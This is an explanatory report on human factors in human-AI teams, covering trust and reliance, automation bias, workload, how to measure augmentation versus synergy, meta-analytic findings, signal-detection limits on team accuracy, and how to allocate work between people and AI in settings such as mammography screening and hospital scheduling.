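# Human factors in human-AI teams: trust, workload, performance measures and bias

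## What a human-AI team is and which human factors matter

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work in a shared task. Its performance depends partly on how good the AI is and partly on how much the people trust it, when they follow it, how much mental effort the work takes and which biases affect their decisions. Researchers have studied such teams in healthcare, aviation, military operations, cybersecurity and education.

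Breast screening is a good example. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to consensus or arbitration. An AI system can replace one of the two readers, or sort the images by risk before anyone reads them, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) describes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Interim results for 80,033 women showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage it counted as evidence that detection had not fallen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*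 (2026), a meta-analysis, supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not to replace the radiologist.

Augmentation means that the radiologist and the AI together do better than the radiologist alone. Synergy means that the pair also does better than the AI alone. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by people only, so it can test for augmentation. It cannot show synergy because the AI read no group of images by itself.

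Trust is a radiologist's attitude that the AI will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of following the AI's advice or leaving the task to it. A radiologist who distrusts the system may still rely on it, for example by accepting its marks at the end of a long shift. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, leads to under-reliance.

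Two more terms describe the state of the person doing the work. Mental workload, also called cognitive load, is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the radiologist might notice a mark on the image, recognise that it sits on an old surgical scar, and foresee what a recall would involve for the patient.

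### From automation to AI

*What is ergonomics?*, from the federation of European ergonomics societies (FEES), gives the definition of human factors, also called ergonomics, that the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000. Under this definition, human factors is both the scientific study of how people interact with the other parts of a system and the work of designing systems with that knowledge. The profession has two aims, human well-being and overall system performance. A screening service that found more cancers by exhausting its radiologists would meet only the second aim.

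Human factors researchers studied automation long before machine learning became common. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, argues that designers who see operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Once the easy work is automated, operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

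Taking over is hard for an operator who has only been watching, and an emergency requires more skill than usual. Manual skills decay without use, so a once experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

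Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task". Checking also takes effort. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that Bainbridge reports, operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

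The argument fits some AI systems better than others. A radiologist can look at the same image as the AI and form an independent opinion, but an operator can't do this when a computer makes decisions faster than anyone can follow. Radiologists do still face the problem of rare events, because with five or six cancers per thousand women, almost every image they see is normal.

Much of the field still uses terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. For example, an image reader might mark 90% of cancers and wrongly mark 5% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, it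 would mark four or five of the cancers and about 50 healthy women. It would classify roughly 95% of the women correctly, but eleven of every twelve marks would be false, and a radiologist could easily learn to ignore them.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance. This matters to anyone buying a system because it means that some misuse and disuse results from decisions made before the operator first uses it.

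The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applied these concerns to AI, mainly in military operations. Its committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI working alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. These conditions are plausible and closely match Bainbridge's concerns, but they are expert judgement. The committee found no existing model that measured how much each element of teaming contributes.

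### Three ways to arrange the work

Experimenters most often study teams in which the AI advises and the person decides. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examines 54 experiments. The AI advised in 32 of them and managed others in only 2. In 18, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision.

The person and the AI can also divide the task, so that the result needs both. In one simulated disaster in Hughes and Habli's sample, a robot clears rubble and enters buildings while a person assesses and treats victims and replaces the robot's battery. In a screening programme, an AI can replace one of the two readers for low-risk images while two radiologists still read the others.

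The AI can also act while the person supervises. On the screen, the difference between advising and acting can look small. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, had each participant monitor four software agents that searched for friendly, neutral and enemy targets. In the "advice" condition, an agent suggested what the target was and the participant classified it. In the "consent" condition, the agent marked the target and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. In the "veto" condition, the agent's mark took effect unless the participant stepped in.

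The difference between consent and veto matters most when the person is not paying attention. An agent that needs consent waits for the person to respond, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead even if it is wrong. Anyone assessing a product should therefore ask what happens when the person does nothing. Moving from advice to veto raises the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) found that whether more automation helps or harms depends on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether the person can stay aware of what is going on.

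Results from one type of human-AI team may not hold for another. Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments in their sample by features such as who leads, who communicates with whom and how much each member's work depends on the others'. They described five types of team, and eight experiments matched no other study. The term "human-AI teaming" covers very different tasks. In one experiment, an AI recommends whether a face matches a record at a building's entrance. In another, two people and an AI fly reconnaissance missions. One author did all the sorting, so the exact boundaries between the types are open to question. The settings also differ from ordinary work, since 29 of the studies used experimental or simulated tasks and 17 used commercial games.

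### What language-model agents change

Most of this research concerns AI with a narrow output, such as a label or a suggested route. Agents built on large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can plan and carry out a series of steps using other software. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of uncertainty that these abilities create.

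Suppose a hospital asks an agent to arrange follow-up appointments. The agent chooses its steps as it goes. It may search records, write to a clinic, meet an obstacle and make a new plan, so nobody can approve all the steps in advance. It may also write a fluent summary of a patient's history that rests on weak evidence, and the reader can't easily judge the evidence from the quality of the writing. A model update, new standing instructions, access to another tool or a growing memory can also change the agent's behaviour from one week to the next, sometimes without the user knowing.

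That last kind of uncertainty makes it harder to judge how far to trust a system, because people learn this from experience, which goes out of date when the system changes. Lou and colleagues also argue that people can share an agent's picture of the situation and still lose control over the agent. A clerk might agree with each step the agent reports yet have no real influence on the plan's direction. The paper is a theoretical commentary, so it offers no evidence of how often this happens.

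Existing experiments do not help much here. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies published from 2007 to 2024 and found that researchers had focused on roles, coordination and shared understanding, and had largely neglected how teams form and how they improve over the long run. An older test is still useful. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that earlier work on interdependence set three conditions: people must be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. All three are harder to meet when an agent's course of action is long and keeps changing.

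### Tool or teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022), a review of 76 empirical studies, uses the term for machines that have a degree of self-direction, hold their own role and work interdependently with people towards a shared goal. The National Academies committee also defends the word, and its best argument is that a team's performance is more than the sum of what its members do separately. Once a person and an AI depend on each other's work, designers should plan for what makes human teams succeed, such as clear communication, backing each other up and compatible ideas of who does what. Designers who think of the AI only as a tool may overlook these factors.

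The committee does not count everything people depend on as a teammate. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither has a role that adapts to the soldier's. The committee does accept non-human team members, since soldiers have long worked with animals. It cites the response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where people, search dogs and drones all had interdependent roles. It also says that being on a team does not make members equal in ability, responsibility or authority.

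Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, argues against calling AI a teammate or partner. People are responsible for the results when they use automation, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" and "active appliances", modelled on the digital camera, which contains a great deal of AI but lets photographers take the picture they want. Calling a machine a partner encourages people to expect understanding it may not have, and makes it easier to blame the machine for an accident. The National Academies committee cites Groom and Nass (2007) for similar points. Human teammates can anticipate one another because they have some idea of what the others know and intend. A machine that lacks this may fail in situations where people would rely on a colleague.

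Some evidence suggests that the "teammate" label affects people. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 participants in which people who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to regard it as a team member. Supporters of the label can take this as a sign that people readily form teams with computers, while critics can point out that an instruction was enough to change how people saw the machine. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preliminary theory that the label also shapes how people respond to disagreements with a machine. On this theory, people who see the machine as a tool will treat a disagreement as a technical question and look at the data, while people who see it as a teammate may feel that it is being unsupportive. People may not accept the label outside the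 laboratory, since *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people at work tend to view AI as a subordinate.

The two sides are closer than their terms suggest. The committee agrees with Shneiderman that a human should be in charge, and its four conditions include the predictability he demands of machines. The animal comparison answers the claim that teammates must be human, but it does not weaken the point about responsibility, since nobody holds the search dog accountable. It seems reasonable to use team research when designing how people and AI coordinate, to name the person responsible for each decision, and to be careful with the word "teammate" in training and marketing, where it is most likely to create false expectations.

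### How the factors affect one another

Trust affects performance mainly by changing how much people rely on the AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connected misuse and disuse of automation to attitudes such as trust. Workload also influences reliance. For example, a busy radiologist may accept the AI's marks because checking them takes time.

These influences can reinforce themselves. A person who trusts a system too much checks it less and becomes prone to automation bias. Less checking reduces situation awareness, so the person misses more of the AI's errors, and unnoticed errors don't reduce trust. False alarms can start the opposite process by lowering trust. The person then stops using the system and works unaided, which raises workload and removes the chance to see when the AI is right. Lowering workload is not enough to solve these problems, given what Bainbridge reported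 about watching a screen on which little happens.

These factors affect the team's performance by changing which advice the person follows. If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 right, a radiologist who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. A radiologist who overrides 6 of the AI's 10 errors but also 8 of its correct answers gets 88, which is worse than the AI alone, despite catching most of its mistakes. If the same radiologist overrides only 3 correct answers, the score is 93.

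## Comparing the team with the human alone and the AI alone

The first measurement should compare performance under three conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. All three need the same scoring and either the same cases or random samples from one pool. Augmentation is the difference between the team's performance and that of the people alone. Synergy, which can be negative, is the difference between the team's performance and that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

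The AI-alone arm often takes little work, since an evaluator can run the system on the test cases and score the output. The system should get only the information it would have in real use. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things the AI cannot. If the output is a probability, the evaluator also has to set the cut-off for a "yes" before seeing any results.

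The human-alone arm is easier to spoil. Someone who has seen the AI's answer to a case can't judge that case afresh, so the evaluator must either give people new cases or randomly assign them to work alone or with the AI. If everyone works alone first, they may learn or tire before they start working with the AI.

### Why a two-way comparison misleads

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds.

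| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than the team, because people's changes to its answers caused a net loss of four correct answers per 100 reviews. With the birds, the team got 17 more images right than the AI did, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. An evaluator who compared the team only with the people alone would miss this difference and conclude that the AI was more useful for the hotel reviews.

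Leaving out the human-alone arm causes a different mistake, which is overstating how much the team improves on its better member. On the bird task, the human-AI team beat the AI by 17 points, but people alone already beat the AI by 8, so the team's gain over people alone was 9 points.

A full comparison is sometimes impossible or less relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that one partner could not do alone. They also accept augmentation as a useful goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Testing the AI alone is still worthwhile in those settings because it shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by keeping a person in charge.

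### Choosing the outcome

Accuracy, the share of cases the team gets right, works well when both kinds of error matter about equally and neither answer is rare. It works badly in breast screening because, with six cancers per thousand women, a reader who called every image normal would be right 99.4% of the time.

When one kind of error does more harm than another, the evaluator can give it more weight. Suppose a screening programme decides that one missed cancer counts as much as 100 unnecessary recalls. Per 1,000 women, one way of working misses one cancer and recalls 80 healthy women, for a weighted total of 180. Another misses two cancers and recalls 30 healthy women, for a weighted total of 230. The second makes fewer errors, 32 against 81, but is worse by this measure. The weight is a judgement about values, and the people responsible should set it before they see which product it favours.

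Time needs to be measured separately, including the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. A cancer screening team that finds as many cancers as before in half the reading time may be a success even with no gain in accuracy. For open-ended work, such as a report or a product idea, quality usually means ratings from experts who don't know whether the human, the AI or the team produced it.

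The spread of results between people also matters. An average can rise because the weakest performers improve while the strongest do not. That suits an organisation that has to guarantee a minimum standard, but a company looking for one winning product idea should care more about the best results than the average.

### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers need a common scale to combine experiments that score work in different ways. One such scale, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. It includes a slight correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 puts the team's average at about 75. If scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than the scores of about 70% of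 the people working alone.

By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When lower numbers are better, as with errors or time, analysts reverse the sign so that a positive g favours the team. A five-point gain produces a larger g among people with similar scores than among people whose scores vary widely, so a buyer also needs the result in its original units.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments on generative AI. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is the result for one outcome in one experimental condition. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

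The second figure rests on much less evidence. Only about one in eleven of the effect sizes (171, from 54 experiments) came with an AI-alone arm. The experiments that include this arm may differ from the rest, so combining the two averages is not a reliable way to estimate how much better the AI performed than the people.

The negative result remained statistically significant when the researchers removed eight outlier experiments, although g moved from −0.35 to −0.20. Another weakness of the augmentation figure is that smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average may be lower than 0.53.

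Neither average is a good forecast for a particular product. More than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, whose tasks, people and AI systems varied widely. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it lags behind the newest AI systems.

The automation could also introduce errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The results are reassuring, but the checks were small, and the researchers call for larger independent ones.

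Augmentation was larger when the AI alone was stronger than the person, when the AI gave an explanation, and when the participants were not crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). Having the person and the AI handle different parts of the task was associated with more augmentation and synergy. But the researchers examined each condition separately and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways, so this result justifies testing such a design but not assuming it will work. A separate re-analysis suggests that feedback plays a role, which matters mainly for training.

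The 2024 analysis found a similar pattern for older AI, most of it not generative. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found a g of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. All 370 effect sizes came from experiments with an AI-alone arm, because Vaccaro and colleagues required one. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the average team in such experiments performs worse than its better member.

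Synergy in the 2024 data also differed by type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Explanations were associated with more augmentation in the 2026 data but made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

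### Why the stronger partner matters

In the 2024 analysis, teams beat both partners when people alone were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This would explain the results for both the birds and the hotel reviews, but their analysis did not test it.

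Another, simpler reason is that a better AI leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. Suppose a person wrongly overrules 5% of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person has to correct about 14% of its errors for the team to be as accurate as the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they have to correct 45% of its errors, and at 95% accuracy they have to correct 95%. At 97%, even correcting every error isn't enough, because the person overrules more right answers than the AI gets wrong.

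As AI improves, augmentation tends to grow while synergy becomes harder to reach. A better AI can even make the team worse, as happened in a user study by Bansal and others that Nalisnick and colleagues cite. An organisation should repeat the three-arm comparison after a major model update, because a person who used to improve accuracy may now reduce it. If the AI alone is clearly better on the outcome that matters, the organisation can let it decide some cases or give the person a different part of the work. It can also keep the person in charge for other reasons, such as accountability, knowing how much accuracy it gives up by doing so.

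A strong human partner does not guarantee synergy either. When the person is better than the AI, augmentation and synergy are equal, because both compare the team with the person alone. The 2024 analysis found a medium-sized gain in these cases, but in the 2026 data, teams beat people by a wide margin only when the AI was the stronger partner. The pattern in the bird experiment may therefore be less common with generative AI.

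### How good could the team be?

Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on a team's performance in yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an image shows a tumour. Each judge's evidence varies from case to case but is stronger on average when there is a tumour. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the difference between the average evidence with and without a tumour, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. If half the images show a tumour and the judge leans towards neither answer, a d′ of 1.5 gives about 77% accuracy and a d′ of 2.0 gives about 84%.

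If the random variation in the two judges' evidence is independent, the best possible team has

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(AI)²)

With a d′ of 1.5 for the person and 2.0 for the AI, the combined d′ is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5, or about 89% accuracy. The formula comes from weighting each judge's evidence by that judge's d′ and adding the two. The difference between this sum's averages for the two kinds of case is d′(human)² + d′(AI)², and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

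To reach this limit, the team has to know how strong each judge's evidence is on every case, but many AI systems show only a yes or a no. *Online Supplement 1*, the supplement to the experiment *Leaving money on the table* (2025), shows how to find the best strategy with such a system. After a "yes" from the AI, the person should need less evidence of their own to agree, and the better the AI, the less they should need. If the AI is right 93% of the time and the person has a d′ of 1.5, the best they can do together is about 93.5%. If the AI also showed how strong its evidence was, they could reach about 95%.

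People using a decision aid usually perform below the level they would reach by ideally combining the aid's evidence with their own. To study this gap, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people an aid that was 93% reliable and compared their performance with seven statistical models of joint decisions. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. Their aided performance was always below the best possible, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their use of the aid enough as it became more valuable.

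Correlated errors lower the limit, because a second opinion adds little if it goes wrong on the same cases as the first. If ρ is the correlation between the random variation in the two judges' evidence, the formula becomes

d′(team)² = (d′(human)² + d′(AI)² − 2ρ × d′(human) × d′(AI)) / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the team's d′ from 2.5 to about 2.1, barely above the AI's 2.0, and a correlation of 0.75 eliminates the team's advantage over the AI alone.

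In practice, human and AI errors overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and an AI model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The committees' errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with the model's, compared with 0.60 between two AI models, so a human second opinion was more useful than one from another model. But practical rules for choosing between the collected answers added little overall.

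Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found little gain from combining people and AI, which gave 69.3% accuracy against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it could not be used to choose which items to send to a person. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated. Instructing the AI to correct for human errors or to reason against the human view rarely produced a useful gain.

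*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that above a certain correlation between the partners' errors, no rule for combining their two answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. The paper's simple formula for this threshold is an approximation for partners who are barely better than chance. The result also fits poorly with the formula above, in which two equally good judges gain something from combining their answers at any correlation below 1. Evaluators can safely conclude that less overlap in errors is better, but should not use the threshold to accept or reject a product.

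An AI's accuracy therefore only partly predicts its value in a team. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. When this separation was better, people using the AI were more likely to score higher than either they or the AI did alone. How people use the AI's confidence in individual cases is a question of appropriate reliance, which evaluators have to measure separately.

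### Estimating a person's ability to work with AI

The three-arm comparison gives averages, but some people may be much better than others at working with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated this ability separately from the ability to solve problems alone. It used existing data from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with a language model. The experimenters randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

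Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. A person's chance of a right answer depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and two difficulties for each question, one for each condition. Getting easy questions in the AI phase therefore doesn't make someone look like a better collaborator.

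People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report counts them as augmentation because they compare the team with the person alone. Both pairings also showed synergy in the stricter sense, because each did better than its stronger member alone, which was GPT-4o in the first pairing and the person in the second. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored only about six points higher than people working with Llama, so a buyer who compared only the models' solo scores would have greatly overestimated the difference between the teams.

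People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of only 0.34, so the best people alone were often, but not always, the best with AI. The correlation may be low partly because three questions are a poor test of anyone's ability. Among people who had answered six questions alone, it was 0.64. Working with AI may still be a partly separate skill, but an employer could not use a test this short to rank individual staff. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew or needed to know did better with it but no better alone. The researchers only observed this, so they can't rule out that such people simply write better instructions.

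AI also narrowed the gap in ability between people. The variance fell by 59%, so the standard deviation fell by roughly a third. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because someone who already gets most questions right has little left to gain.

Riedl and Weidmann's results qualify the negative average in the meta-analysis, and a second dataset suggests why. It held 65,840 answers from 1,621 people who received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it. Those teams also did better on average than either the human alone or the AI alone, but people did worse with the AI than without it on every question the AI got wrong. In the chat experiment, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. A conversation may help people work out an answer that neither partner had at the start. Formulas for combining two finished answers leave out this possibility.

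The evidence for this is still narrow. Each question had one right answer, and the datasets differed in their tasks, their AI systems and whether people could talk to the AI. Newer models also get far more questions of this kind right on their own, which leaves a person less to add. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the advice questions as a sample from a wider set, the team's lead over both partners held for the two tasks on judging sentiment but not for logical reasoning, so a team that beats both partners on one set of questions may not do so on another.

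### A field experiment with product developers

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested AI on creative work at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, 791 professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know which condition each proposal came from rated the 550 proposals for quality.

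Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a second person to someone with AI barely changed the average score, and the difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant.

The pattern was somewhat different for the best proposals. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI. People working alone with AI showed no clear gain. A company that needs one excellent idea might still want the second person, although the difference between pairs with AI and people working alone with AI could be due to chance.

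AI helped people produce ideas more than it helped them choose among them. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The final proposals with AI were still better because the initial ideas were better. They were also more than twice as long, but among people without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings, so length probably doesn't explain the gain. Proposals written with AI resembled one another more, which could matter to a company that wants a varied set of ideas.

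The experiment, which used experienced staff and real business problems, supports the meta-analysis on augmentation. It covered one company, one day of remote work and pairs who mostly did not know each other. It can't show synergy, because GPT-4 wrote no proposals alone. This gap is serious because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. The AI alone might have scored just as well, or the participants' choices and corrections might have raised the scores. The researchers could have tested this by giving GPT-4 the same problems and having the same experts evaluate its proposals.

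## Dividing the work between person and AI

Human factors researchers use the term "function allocation" for deciding who does what. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, AI helped people write better ideas but did not help them pick the best one. A single score for the whole task would not show this difference. The result suggests that people should use AI to help produce ideas but choose among them without it, although the experiment did not test that arrangement.

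A designer first breaks the task into steps small enough for one partner to do alone. Before assigning a step, the designer asks which partner does it better, and who could notice a failure and repair it before it does harm. Evaluators can answer the first question with the three-way comparison if they score each step separately. The answer to the second question often changes the assignment, because the partner who is better at a step may also fail in ways that nobody else can see.

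### Finding the steps

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A machine's share of the work can differ from stage to stage. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over later stages as well.

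The table applies the procedure to the example of the hospital agent that arranges follow-up appointments. A real hospital would have to measure whether a person or the agent does each step better.

| Step | Stage | Who does it better | Who can notice and repair a failure | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find patients who need a follow-up | Gather | AI, which can search every record | A clerk who has the ward's own discharge list | AI searches, clerk compares the two lists |
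| Judge how urgent each case is | Analyse | Nurse, who has met the patients | Nurse or doctor, from the notes | Nurse judges, AI collects the relevant notes |
| Choose a clinic and date | Decide | AI, which can compare all free slots | Clerk, until the letter goes out | AI proposes, clerk confirms urgent cases |
| Book the slot and send the letter | Act | AI, which is faster | Clinic or patient, perhaps days later | AI books, clerk also phones urgent patients |

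When an AI lists patients for a clerk to review and overlooks one, the list will still look normal. However careful the clerk is, they can't find the mistake from the list alone, so they need a second source to check it against.

In interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed, the designer also considers how the partners can help each other. For each step, the designer rates whether each partner could do it alone reliably, do it alone with some errors, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The designer then rates whether the other partner's help would be essential, make the work faster or more reliable, or add nothing.

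These ratings show what the design has to provide. Suppose the hospital wants the AI to judge urgency and the nurse to make its judgements more reliable. The nurse would have to see the notes behind each judgement, know which kinds of case the AI tends to misjudge, and be able to change the result. If the hospital can't provide all that, listing the nurse in the table is not much of a safeguard.

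Handing work over also takes time. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) presents a toolkit that models shared work as a network and simulates it, so designers can compare the demands of different ways of dividing the work before they pay for a prototype. The hospital could more simply count how often the clerk would have to stop, read and reply on a normal day.

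### What more automation costs

A higher degree of automation (DOA) tends to help while the machine works but do more harm when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

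The meta-analysis ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 that they always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation was also associated with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29), although the workload result was not quite statistically significant.

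The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though only two of them measured recovery. One likely reason is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation, which helps them take over when needed.

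The analysis used rankings, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size. A designer still has to weigh frequent small gains against rare large losses. For example, if a more automated design saves one minute on every routine case but each failure takes ten hours longer to fix, the design saves time overall only if it fails less than once in about 600 cases.

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the others used students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning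 argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in them.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close while the computer aid kept working, and a more automated aid may well be better at helping crews manage such faults. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings did show the trend that the lumberjack effect predicts.

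The point about the valve is convincing, but it only weakens the evidence against the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect occurs among professionals in real plants is an open question. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. also found benefits in a complex control environment. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. They concluded that an intermediate level could bring much of the benefit at a lower cost.

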